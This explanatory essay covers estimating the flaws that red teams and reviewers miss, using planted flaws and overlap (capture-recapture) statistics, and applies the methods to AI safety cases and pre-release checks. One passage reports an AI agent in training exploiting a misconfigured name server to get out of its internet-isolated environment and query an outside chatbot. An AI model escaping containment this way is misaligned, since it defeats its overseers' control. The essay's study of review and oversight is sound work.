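# Planted flaws as a measure of how much red teams and reviewers miss

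## Why a reviewer's catch rate is hard to know

A red team is a group of people or AI systems whose job is to find ways a system can fail or be misused, and to report them as a list of flaws. Suppose two red teams each report ten flaws, one in a system that has 12 and the other in a system that has 100. Whoever commissioned the work sees two lists of the same length and cannot tell from them that the first team found 83% of the flaws and the second found 10%. If engineers then fix everything on both lists, they release one system with 2 flaws and one with 90.

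Software inspectors, journal referees and factory quality controllers all have this problem, and had it before there were language models to test.

### Flaws, catches and misses

A flaw is anything in the material that the reviewer ought to find, such as a bug in a program, a harmful behaviour in a chatbot, or a false step in an argument. A miss is a flaw that the reviewer did not report. A false alarm is a report of a flaw that isn't there. The catch rate is the share of the flaws in the material that a reviewer or team finds.

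False alarms make a reviewer's list longer without raising the catch rate. In one trial in *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), inspectors looked for security defects in written software requirements. Those who used the paper's reading technique reported an average of 4.5 false defects each, and those who worked only from a standard list of security requirements reported 6.0. Researchers had to check the reported defects by hand, in pairs, to get these counts. If four of the ten items from the team with the 12-flaw system were false alarms, its catch rate would be 6 out of 12, or 50%, but its list would still have ten items.

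Catchability is the probability that a given reviewer finds a given flaw, while a catch rate covers a whole set of flaws. A reviewer might have a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy flaws and a 10% chance of finding each of ten hard ones. On average this reviewer finds ten of the twenty, a catch rate of 50%, though no flaw in the set has a catchability of 50%. On material with only hard flaws, the same reviewer's catch rate would drop to 10%. A catch rate therefore depends on the material as well as the reviewer, and it may not carry over to the next job.

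In an experiment, the organisers can set the number of flaws beforehand. *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), for example, scored participants against a list of 48 known security flaws in a design. A participant who reported 20 flaws, 12 of them on the list, would have a catch rate of 25% (the paper's term is recall), and 60% of the report would be correct (precision). These scores depend on the list being complete. If a participant found a 49th flaw, it would be counted as a false alarm unless the experimenters added it to the list.

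Outside experiments, there is usually no complete list of the flaws a reviewer could have found. People learn that a flaw exists only when somebody finds it, so the record leaves out the misses. Some come to light later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. Limited use by its own staff revealed new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Such discoveries establish a minimum number of misses but no maximum, and how fast the minimum rises depends on how many people use the system and how closely they watch it.

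A catch rate also depends on how flaws are counted. If fifty differently worded prompts all get past the same weak filter, one red team will record one flaw and another will record fifty. Neither is wrong, but a catch rate means little unless the flaws caught and the flaws present are counted the same way.

Not knowing the catch rate matters most when a review finds nothing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that much of the work on AI safety arguments presents a system as safe to deploy because its developer cannot find issues with it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the developer was to find issues if they existed. A team that finds nothing has learned a good deal if it catches nine serious flaws in ten, but very little if it catches one in ten.

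### Two ways to estimate the misses

One remedy is to plant flaws on purpose, which engineers also call seeded flaws. The organiser might insert 20 without telling the reviewer what or where they are. If the reviewer catches 10, the organiser infers that the reviewer also caught about half of the real flaws, meaning those already in the material. This inference holds only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones, and if the reviewer does not search differently because they suspect a test.

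The other remedy needs no planted flaws, but it needs at least two reviewers who work independently on the same material. If each finds ten flaws and nine are the same, there are probably few left to find. If they have only one in common, there are probably many more. The method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. It can badly underestimate the remaining flaws when the reviewers have the same blind spots, because two people who can each see only the easy flaws will agree almost perfectly and miss all the hard ones.

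### The checks before a release

An AI model from one of the large developers goes through several checks before the public can use it: red teaming, an audit of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a sign-off. The details differ between companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, deployment to staff, and external deployment. Before each move to the next stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to a summary by a Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

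During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a computing environment cut off from the internet and has groups of its own strongest models look for a way out. The flaws in this kind of red teaming are holes in the containment, often ordinary bugs or wrong settings. 日本時事新聞 reports that on September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited one, a badly configured name server (the part of a network that turns names into addresses), to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes. Before a public release, an automated in-house attacker also tests the most advanced models for robustness. The flaws in these tests are harmful behaviours, in which the right prompting gets the model to do something it should have refused.

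The alignment tests come before staff can use the model on real work. Some check for particular failures, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay records of work done with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. The flaws here are dispositions, which are harder to pin down than bugs because a model might act on one in only one conversation out of ten thousand. Outside groups have begun to take part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors to work inside the company on alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

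Reviewers also examine written arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The developer writes it, and an internal or external reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision-makers. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. AI companies are less far along, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "an aspirational north star". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes risk reports, which serve a similar purpose.

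In such a document a flaw is an error in the argument or its evidence, and some errors are as clear-cut as a software bug. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. Its other objections took more judgement. In METR's view, the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and the argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion. Counting the flaws in a report therefore doesn't show how many flaws the model has, since a seriously flawed argument can be made for a harmless model and a tidy one for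 a dangerous model.

Reviewers of arguments can also raise false alarms, and there may be nobody to judge whether their objections are sound. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. They pointed out that the case never defines "severe harm", which is hard to dispute. They also gave two counterexamples to its premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 through an erroneous software deployment. But the reviewers had set the financial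 threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, and Knight Capital's loss is less than half of that. The CrowdStrike case still supports their objection, but the Knight Capital example looks like a small flaw in the review.

Sometimes a finding is a difference of opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. That could be an error by Anthropic or a judgement on which informed people differ. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, it listed "areas of disagreement" under a separate heading from problems of information and rigour. Anyone who wants a catch rate for this kind of review has to decide which of these kinds of finding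 to count.

The last stage is sign-off, where the flaw to catch is a release that should not go ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that the advisory group works from two documents, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards hold. People who decide from reports will have trouble catching what the reports leave out. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's nonprofit oversight, quotes court testimony by the board committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. Those two requests are catches, like the ten flaws on each red team's list, but the number of other releases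 that should have been delayed is unknown.

### Why reviewers miss things

A reviewer may miss a flaw through lack of skill, lack of time or access, or lack of diligence (effort and attention). Suppose three reviewers each catch four errors out of ten. The first does not know the field well enough to recognise the other six. The second is an expert who had two days and never saw the underlying data. The third had the knowledge, the time and the data, but skimmed. Their catch rates are identical, but the remedies differ. The first case calls for training or a different reviewer, the second for more time and documents, and the third for some reason to read properly.

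Skill limits how well people can review safety arguments. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, notes that the work takes considerable expertise and that an argument's author may write as if the reviewer knew the system as well as its developers do. The second problem is partly a lack of access, because an expert without that context can fail in the same way as a novice.

Limits of time and access are the easiest to document, because careful reviewers state them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their own review "relatively lightweight" and base it solely on Anthropic's report. The six people on the DeepMind review each spent about one day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and did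 not see its hazard analyses, if there were any. METR had far more information when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anyone who wants to check METR's work has less information than METR had, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

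A review's scope note does not record how diligent the reviewer was. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search for weaknesses in a safety case can become superficial, and it cites confirmation bias and reviewers' uneven expertise as causes. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. It is hard to tell from outside whether a superficial review reflects a lack of skill or a lack of effort. The difference matters when several reviewers check the same work in turn, because adding a reviewer may change how hard the others try but does not change their skill. An earlier reviewer who knows that another check follows might leave the hard parts to it, and a later reviewer might trust that the earlier one did them. Psychologists call this kind of reduced effort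 social loafing.

Planting errors in written risk reports would be one way to start measuring how much their reviewers miss. An organiser could insert an error like the miscounted survey answer that METR caught into a private copy that goes only to the reviewers. One web search and one search of preprints found no developer or evaluator that has planted errors in its own risk report or safety case to test the reviewers. Two searches cannot rule it out, and a company that ran such a test internally might well not disclose it. An overlap estimate may be easier to get. Anthropic released its pilot report on sabotage risk with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, and someone could compare the two lists of objections, provided the two sets of reviewers worked without seeing each other's findings.

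## Estimating missed flaws by planting known ones

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM's Federal Systems Division devised a method of planting errors in a program to estimate how many other errors remained in it. He proposed the method in internal memoranda, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (Rudner, 1977), a report for the US Air Force. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, cites a 1972 technical report by Mills. In Mills's version, one member of the test team plants the errors and the others look for them.

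At about the same time, Gerald Weinberg's *The Psychology of Computer Programming* suggested a similar scheme called "bebugging", mainly to train and motivate programmers. Weinberg took the idea from radar surveillance, where artificial aircraft on the screen kept operators alert through long shifts and showed how many they were spotting. Mills, by contrast, wanted to know how many of the program's own errors remained.

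### The estimate

Call the number of planted flaws S and the number of those that the reviewer catches s. The reviewer also finds r real flaws, out of an unknown total N. The catch rate is s/S on the planted flaws and r/N on the real ones. If the two rates are equal, then r/N = s/S, and so

N = r × S ÷ s

Suppose the organiser plants 20 flaws and the reviewer reports 45, of which 15 are planted and 30 are real. The reviewer caught 75% of the planted flaws. If the reviewer also caught 75% of the real flaws, the material had 40 real flaws and the reviewer missed 10.

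The organiser knows where all the planted flaws are and can remove the five that the reviewer missed, but the ten missed real flaws remain. Mills's method estimates how many missed real flaws there are but doesn't show where they are.

### How far off the estimate can be

A reviewer whose long-run catch rate is 75% will catch exactly 15 of 20 planted flaws only about one time in five, and reviewers with other catch rates could also catch 15. The exact 95% interval for the catch rate, given 15 out of 20, runs from about 51% to 91%. A reviewer at the lower end would have a 2.5% chance of catching 15 or more, and one at the upper end would have a 2.5% chance of catching 15 or fewer.

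Dividing the 30 real finds by each end of the interval gives a total of between about 33 and 59 real flaws, so the reviewer may have missed as few as 3 or as many as 29. That is a wide range for someone deciding on a release. Planting more flaws narrows the range. If the reviewer had caught 75 out of 100, the interval for the catch rate would run from about 65% to 83%, and the total from about 36 to 46.

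Even these ranges are too narrow, because luck affects the real finds as well. A reviewer with a catch rate of 75% who faces 40 real flaws will find 30 on average, but could easily find 27 or 33. To allow for both kinds of luck at once, statisticians treat the review as a draw from an urn. Rudner describes a blindfolded person who takes balls out of an urn without putting any back. In the running example, the urn holds 20 red balls (the planted flaws) and an unknown number N of white ones (the real flaws). The person draws 45 balls, and 15 turn out to be red. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The probability of that draw is then

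C(20, 15) × C(N, 30) ÷ C(N + 20, 45)

The number of red balls drawn follows the hypergeometric distribution. The probability of drawing exactly 15 is about 25% if N is 40, about 3% if N is 60, and less than 1% if N is 30. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of N that makes the observed draw most probable. It equals the total number of finds times the number of planted flaws, divided by the number of planted finds and rounded down, minus the number of planted flaws. Here, 45 × 20 ÷ 15 = 60, and 60 − 20 = 40. (The draw is equally probable if N is 39, a tie that occurs whenever the division leaves no remainder.) Apart from the rounding, this is the same as the simple formula.

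The same distribution gives limits for N, the real total. If N is above 63, a draw of 45 has less than a 2.5% chance of including 15 or more planted flaws. If N is below 31, it has less than a 2.5% chance of including 15 or fewer. The 95% interval for N is therefore 31 to 63, which puts the number of real flaws the reviewer missed between 1 and 33.

In a two-page note, *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) showed how to obtain correct confidence limits and maximum-likelihood estimates from the results of Mills's test. The title uses the ecologists' term because planted errors play the part of marked fish. They treated testing with a fixed sample size separately from sequential testing, in which the results determine when to stop.

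The stopping rule affects which counts are likely, so it can bias the estimate. Suppose the material has 40 real flaws and 20 planted ones, the reviewer finds them in random order, and the organiser ends the review at the 15th planted catch. The 20 planted flaws divide the sequence into 21 stretches, with an average of 40/21 real flaws in each. By the 15th planted catch, the reviewer has gone through 15 stretches and found an average of 28.6 real flaws. The formula then gives an estimate of 38.1, nearly two too few. Multiplying by S + 1 (21) instead of S (20) removes the bias, so 30 real finds under this rule would give an estimate of 42 real flaws.

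When the number of finds is fixed, the bias goes the other way. In one of Rudner's examples, a program has 270 errors, 60 of them marked, and a tester finds 60. The estimates average 284. Rudner's remedy is to add one to each of the three counts and subtract one from the result, which brings the average back to 270. In the running example, the correction only changes the estimate from 40 to 39.4. A real review usually ends at a deadline, so it follows neither stopping rule. But if the reviewer has the same chance of finding every flaw, independently of the others, the urn calculation still holds once the total number of finds is known.

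With few planted flaws, the estimate can also take only a few values. If the organiser had planted 5 flaws instead of 20 and the reviewer had again found 30 real ones, the estimated total could only be 30, 37.5, 50, 75 or 150. Catching three of the five planted flaws would give an estimate of 20 missed real flaws. Catching one more would lower that to 7.5, and catching one fewer would raise it to 45. If the reviewer caught none of the five, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

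All these intervals treat each planted flaw as an independent trial. If ten of the 20 are variations on one trick, a reviewer will probably catch all ten or miss all ten, depending on whether they know the trick. The interval for 15 out of 20 is then too narrow.

### When the reviewer catches every planted flaw

If the organiser plants only three flaws and the reviewer catches all three, the formula gives a catch rate of 100% and an estimate of zero missed real flaws. But a reviewer who catches only half of all flaws would still catch all three planted ones one time in eight, so the perfect score is weak evidence that no real flaws were missed.

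A reviewer with catch rate p catches all S planted flaws with probability p × p × … × p, or p to the power S. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the catch rate at which this probability is exactly 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 0.05^(1/S)

For three planted flaws, the bound is the cube root of 0.05, or about 0.37, so catching all three rules out only catch rates below 37%. The last column of the table applies each bound to a reviewer who also found 30 real flaws, without accounting for chance variation in how many real flaws the reviewer finds.

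| Planted flaws, all caught | 95% lower bound on the catch rate | Real flaws missed at that bound, if the reviewer found 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | about 51 |
| 10 | 74% | about 10 |
| 30 | 90% | about 3 |
| 59 | 95% | about 2 |

To establish a catch rate of at least 95% at this level of confidence, an organiser needs to plant at least 59 flaws, and the reviewer has to catch all of them. For a catch rate of at least 99%, the minimum is 299. A risk report of ordinary length could hardly contain 59 planted errors without the reviewer noticing something odd. An organiser who wanted a bound that tight would have to spread the errors over many reports, and would then learn the average catch rate across those reviews rather than the rate in any one of them.

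Mills also used planted errors to test claims about how many real errors a program has. The organiser claims that the program has at most k real errors, plants S errors, and lets the testers work until they have caught all S. If they find more than k real errors along the way, the claim is false. Otherwise, Mills assigned it a confidence of S ÷ (S + k + 1). For the claim that a program has no real errors, k is zero, so 10 planted errors give a confidence of 10/11, or 91%, and 49 give 98%.

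The 91% is the chance that the test would have exposed a real error if the program had exactly one. The testers would come across that error and the ten planted ones in random order, so the real one is equally likely to be in any of the eleven positions. They stop once they have caught all ten planted errors, so they miss the real one only if it comes last, and the chance of that is 1 in 11. Pfleeger misreads the 91% as the probability that the program has no errors.

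The probability that the program has no errors also depends on how common error-free programs are. If half of all similar programs have no errors and the other half have one each, a program that passes has a 92% chance of being error-free, close to Pfleeger's figure. If only one in ten has no errors and the rest have one each, the chance is 55%. Likewise, a red team that catches every planted flaw and reports nothing else has passed a test of its skill, but the chance that the system has no flaws also depends on how likely it was to have them before the test.

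### How many to plant, and whether to plant at all

Rudner shows how to choose beforehand how many errors to plant and how many the tester should find. The organiser roughly guesses the total number of errors, say 150 including the planted ones, and decides how far off the estimate can typically be, say 30. Rudner's curves show that the number planted multiplied by the number found should then be about 2,000. The organiser could plant 40 errors and let the tester find 50, of which about 13 would be planted. Only 110 of the 150 errors are real, so an estimate that is typically off by 30 is off by more than a quarter of the number the organiser wants to know.

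That is a lot of planting for a modest result, which raises the question of whether testers could do as well without it. In *Estimating the Number of Faults*, Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999) compared three ways of estimating the number of faults in a program that fails occasionally during a period of testing.

In the simplest method, called removal, testers correct each fault when it first causes a failure and record only the time. They estimate the number of faults from how quickly the failure rate falls. If new faults appear at ten a day at first and later at five a day, the testers have probably removed about half. Early in testing, however, the rate has barely fallen, so it is hard to tell a few faults that each show up often from many faults that each show up rarely.

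Marking (the paper's term is recapture) helps separate these cases. The testers fix a fault but leave a counter in its place, which records each time the program would have hit the fault again. The counters show how often a typical fault comes up. Planted faults give the same information before the testers have found anything.

Lloyd and colleagues calculated the standard error of each estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) for a program with 400 real faults. At the lowest level of testing they considered, where each fault had about an 18% chance of showing up, the standard error was 737 for removal alone, which makes the estimate useless. Adding 40 planted faults reduced it to 139, and adding 200 reduced it to 73. Marking without any planted faults did about as well as planting 40, with a standard error of 137. They also simulated each design 500 times. Removal alone gave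 no finite estimate in 54% of the runs, because failures had not become noticeably less frequent. With 40 planted faults, this still happened in 32% of the runs.

Planting helps less as testing goes on. When each fault has about an 83% chance of showing up, the standard error is 18.5 for removal alone and 12.7 with 200 planted faults. But the testers have dealt with 50% more faults in the second case, and they could have spent that effort looking for more real ones. Lloyd and colleagues therefore compared the designs at an equal number of detections. On that basis, planting brings no gain once testers have found roughly two thirds of the faults, and removal alone is then better than marking. The researchers caution that this conclusion depends on assuming that every detection takes the same effort.

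The finding about light testing is more useful for red teams and document reviewers. The organiser lacks an estimate of the total, so cannot tell whether a review has passed the two-thirds mark. Removal also needs a steady search with recorded times, in which every fault is equally likely to turn up next. Someone who reads a risk report once from front to back does not search that way, and may find fewer faults towards the end because of tiredness or because the appendices contain fewer claims. An organiser who receives only a finished list has no times to work with, and can learn the catch rate only from planted flaws or another reviewer. However, the comparison leaves out the work of making the planted faults. A one-character bug takes seconds to insert, but a believable false step in a safety argument might take an expert a day.

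### The premises

The method depends on four premises:

1. Planted and real flaws are equally catchable.
2. Reviewers cannot tell planted flaws from real ones.
3. The organiser classifies every find correctly as planted, real or a false alarm.
4. Planting flaws does not change how people review.

The hardest condition to meet is that planted and real flaws are equally easy to catch, because nobody knows what the undiscovered flaws are like. If the reviewer catches 75% of the planted flaws and finds 30 real ones, the estimate is 40 real flaws, 10 of them missed. But if the reviewer catches only 50% of the real flaws, there are actually 60, and the reviewer missed 30. Planting more flaws would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not correct this error.

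The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes a lake that holds chub and trout. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and put them back. Anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, so the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. The wardens can use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout only if the two species are equally easy to catch, or if they know how much easier one is to catch than the other. They could avoid this problem by tagging trout, but a software tester can't do the same with unknown real faults, because a fault is no longer unknown once someone has found it.

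The estimate can still be accurate when flaws differ in difficulty, as long as the planted set has the same mix as the real one. In an example of Rudner's, a program has 1,900 real errors and 100 planted ones, and in both groups 60% are easy, 30% medium and 10% hard. A tester finds 551 real errors and 29 planted ones, but no hard errors of either kind. The formula still gives the correct total, 551 × 100 ÷ 29 = 1,900. If the organiser had planted 100 easy errors instead, the same tester would have caught 40 of them, and the estimate would have dropped to about 1,380. Pfleeger suggests copying the mix from the records of similar past projects, but warns that the projects may be less similar than they seem. Lloyd and colleagues cite earlier work by Yip in which the estimates also perform well when planted and real faults are found at different rates, provided the ratio between the rates is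 known and constant.

A reviewer may be able to recognise planted flaws, perhaps because they share a style or show up in the file's edit history. If the reviewer then hunts for them, the catch rate for planted flaws rises while the rate for real ones stays the same, and the estimate of missed flaws comes out too low. If the reviewer doesn't bother to report them, the estimate comes out too high. *Fault-Based Testing* adds that testers can also break the method by designing test cases to detect particular planted faults.

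Even a few classification mistakes distort the estimate. If the organiser mistakes one of the 15 planted catches for a real flaw because the reviewer described it in unexpected terms, the counts become 14 planted and 31 real. The estimated total then rises from 40 to 44, and the estimated number missed from 10 to 13. If instead 6 of the 30 finds counted as real are false alarms, the estimated total should be 32, with 8 missed. Such mistakes are more likely in a review of a written argument, where some objections are differences of opinion, than in a search for bugs.

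Finally, the 75% describes a reviewer working on material with planted flaws. A reviewer who knows or suspects that flaws were planted may read more carefully than usual. The estimate for that review is still sound, because the extra care applies to planted and real flaws alike, but it would be wrong to carry the 75% over to a later review in which the reviewer knows nothing was planted. Planted flaws may also take up some of the reviewer's time, or lead a reviewer who expects 20 of them to stop after finding about that many. The reviewer then misses more flaws of both kinds, and the estimate for that review remains sound unless the change affects one kind more than the other, for instance if a reviewer who suspects a test concentrates on the sort of slip that is easy to insert.

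## Estimating missed flaws from the overlap between reviewers

An organiser who cannot invent believable flaws can use the flaws one reviewer finds instead. Suppose reviewer A finds 20 flaws in a document and reviewer B, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on A's list. B therefore caught half of the flaws that A found. If B caught the same share of all the flaws in the document, B's 15 are half of the total, which is therefore 30. The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so the reviewers together missed about 5.

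Write a and b for the number of flaws that each reviewer finds, and m for the number on both lists. The estimated total is

N = a × b ÷ m

Ecologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It is the same calculation as Mills's, with A's finds in place of the planted flaws. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the change to a 1973 report by S. L. Basin, who replaced the planted errors with a second tester. A's finds are real flaws, so nobody has to make imitations, but most of the method's problems arise because they include only the flaws that A was able to find.

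El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same estimate from a table with one unknown cell.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 10 | 10 |
| A missed it | 5 | unknown |

B found half of the flaws that A found. If A finding a flaw makes no difference to B's chances of finding it, B also found half of the flaws that A missed, which puts 5 in the unknown cell. Statisticians measure departures from this assumption with the odds ratio, which is the number of flaws both found times the number neither found, divided by the product of the other two cells. It equals 1 if the reviewers are independent. If it is 3, both reviewers missed 15 flaws instead of 5.

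As with planted flaws, the simple formula tends to overestimate slightly, and it fails when the lists have nothing in common. The correction Rudner used for planted flaws, which Douglas Chapman published in 1951, gives 21 × 16 ÷ 11 − 1, or 29.5, and still gives an estimate when the overlap is zero.

That figure has a wide margin of error because the overlap depends partly on luck. We can reuse the urn calculation for planted flaws, with A's 20 finds as the red balls. If the total is above 46, the chance of 10 or more shared finds is less than 2.5%. Even if the total is only 25, the number already found, an overlap of 10 or fewer would occur about 6% of the time. The 95% interval is therefore 25 to 46, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from 0 to 21 flaws. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* observes that most research on inspections has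 focused on single estimates, although intervals are more informative.

### Differences in skill and difficulty

The two-reviewer formula allows one reviewer to be better than the other. In the example, A caught about 67% of the 30 flaws and B caught 50%. It doesn't allow some flaws to be harder than others. Ecologists have a family of models that differ in what they let vary, and Briand and colleagues describe four that suit inspections:

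- In the simplest model (M0), every reviewer has the same chance of finding every flaw.
- The skill model (Mt) lets reviewers differ but makes all flaws equally hard. The "t" stands for time, because an ecologist catches more animals on some days than on others.
- The difficulty model (Mh, for heterogeneity) lets flaws differ but makes all reviewers equally good.
- The combined model (Mth) lets both vary, and multiplies a factor for the reviewer by a factor for the flaw.

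Even the combined model does not account for specialists. It assumes that a reviewer's skill is the same for every kind of flaw, so it does not fit a statistician who catches every statistical error and no legal ones.

Much of the software literature recommends the difficulty model with the jackknife estimator, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978. To apply it, the organiser leaves out each reviewer in turn and sees how many different flaws remain. Suppose four reviewers find 30 different flaws, and 8 of these have only one finder. Leaving out a reviewer loses only the flaws that nobody else found, an average of 2, so three reviewers would find about 28. The jackknife then assumes that the number of missed flaws shrinks in proportion to one over the number of reviewers. Three reviewers would miss a third more than four do. That third is the 2 flaws, so four reviewers miss 6 and the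 total is 36. With D different flaws, f1 of them found by exactly one reviewer, and k reviewers, the formula is

N = D + f1 × (k − 1) ÷ k

More elaborate versions also use the number of flaws with two or more finders. Another estimator for the difficulty model, by the statistician Anne Chao, compares the flaws with one finder to those with exactly two, f2:

N = D + f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

The choice between the jackknife formula and Chao's can matter a great deal. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives a worked example with six batches of bug reports. They contain 12 different bugs, of which 7 appear in one batch and 2 appear in two. The jackknife formula puts the total at about 18, which leaves about 6 bugs still to find. Chao's formula puts it at about 24, as does the paper's combined model, which leaves about 12.

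Chao's formula gives the smallest total consistent with the sample, so it errs low, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes when applying it to variations on prompts. But this holds only with a reasonable number of samples. With two reviewers of unequal skill, the formula can give a total that is far too high. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections in which all the defects were easy to find but one inspector was nine times as able as the other. Chao's estimate for the difficulty model was typically more than four times the true number, while Chapman's was 10% too low.

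### When some flaws are harder than others

Suppose two reviewers independently check a document with 20 easy flaws and 30 hard ones. Each has a 90% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any hard one, so each finds 18 easy flaws and 3 hard ones on average, 21 in all. The chance that both find a given flaw is 81% if it is easy and 1% if it is hard, so the expected overlap is 16.2 + 0.3 = 16.5 flaws.

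The formula gives 21 × 21 ÷ 16.5, or about 27 flaws, but there are actually 50. The reviewers have found 25 or 26 different flaws, so the organiser would conclude that they missed one, when they missed about 24.

The error arises because the flaws A finds are a poor sample of the flaws in the document. Easy flaws make up 40% of all the flaws but 86% of those A finds. B catches 79% of the flaws A finds but only 42% of all the flaws. The odds ratio here is about 20, even though neither reviewer influences the other, because a flaw that A finds is probably easy, so B will probably find it too.

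In general, when two reviewers have the same chance p of finding any given flaw, and p varies between flaws, the estimate comes out near

N × (average of p)² ÷ (average of p²)

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so any error makes the estimate too low. In the example, the average of p is 0.42 and the average of p² is 0.33, so the estimate is 53% of the true number of flaws. Small differences in p lower the estimate only slightly. If the easy flaws had a 60% chance of being found and the hard ones 40%, the estimate would be 48.

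More reviewers would improve the estimate. Four reviewers like these would find about 30 different flaws, about 9 of them found by only one reviewer. The simple jackknife would then give an estimate of 37 and Chao's formula 46, both better than 27. But the jackknife, which is the method usually recommended in the literature, would still leave out 13 of the 20 flaws the reviewers didn't find.

Estimating the easy and hard flaws separately would remove the bias, giving 18 × 18 ÷ 16.2 = 20 easy flaws and 3 × 3 ÷ 0.3 = 30 hard ones. But with an expected overlap of 0.3, the two lists would have no hard flaw in common in most reviews, and the formula would divide by zero. The organiser would also need to know which flaws were hard.

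Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) tried to avoid this problem by sorting flaws according to how many inspectors had found them. Briand and colleagues summarise the experiment, in which inspectors looked for 38 spelling and grammar errors planted in a text. Without sorting, the skill model gave too low a total. Separating the errors found by more than 40% of inspectors from the rest improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Putting the errors found by only one inspector in a separate class made it too high.

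Runeson and Wohlin (1998) then used results from earlier inspections to adjust the second kind of sorting, and tested it on C programs with 16 to 35 defects. The estimates were significantly better than those without sorting. But the unsorted estimates were consistently too high, which Runeson and Wohlin attributed to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects. The correction therefore succeeded in a case where the usual problem, many hard defects that nobody finds, barely arose.

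### When reviewers are not independent

Reviewers can also influence each other's lists or share an influence. Two people who trained in the same place may check the same things first and skip the same appendix. Reviewers who divide the document between them will find few of the same flaws. The table shows how this affects the estimate when a document has 40 flaws and each reviewer finds 20.

| How the reviewers work | Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
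|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared habits | 16 | 24 | 25 | 1 | 16 |
| Independently | 10 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Mostly divided work | 2 | 38 | 200 | 162 | 2 |

The estimates rank the three reviews in the wrong order. They suggest that the pair with shared habits missed almost no flaws, when that pair actually missed the most. The pair who divided the work missed the fewest but has the highest estimate.

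The organiser cannot tell from two reviewers' lists whether their findings are dependent. The lists give three counts (flaws found by both, by A only and by B only), and the model has three unknowns (the total number of flaws and the two catch rates). If the overlap is not zero, some values of the unknowns will fit the counts exactly, so no test of fit can detect dependence. A third reviewer raises the number of counts to seven. The organiser can then estimate the dependence between each pair, but must still assume that there is no further dependence among all three.

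In 1997, Nader Ebrahimi proposed extending the skill model to allow for inspectors who collaborate or specialise. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend avoiding both situations, with inspectors neither looking for different kinds of defect nor sharing a speciality. This advice is awkward for anyone who mainly wants to find flaws, because inspectors find more of them when they divide the work.

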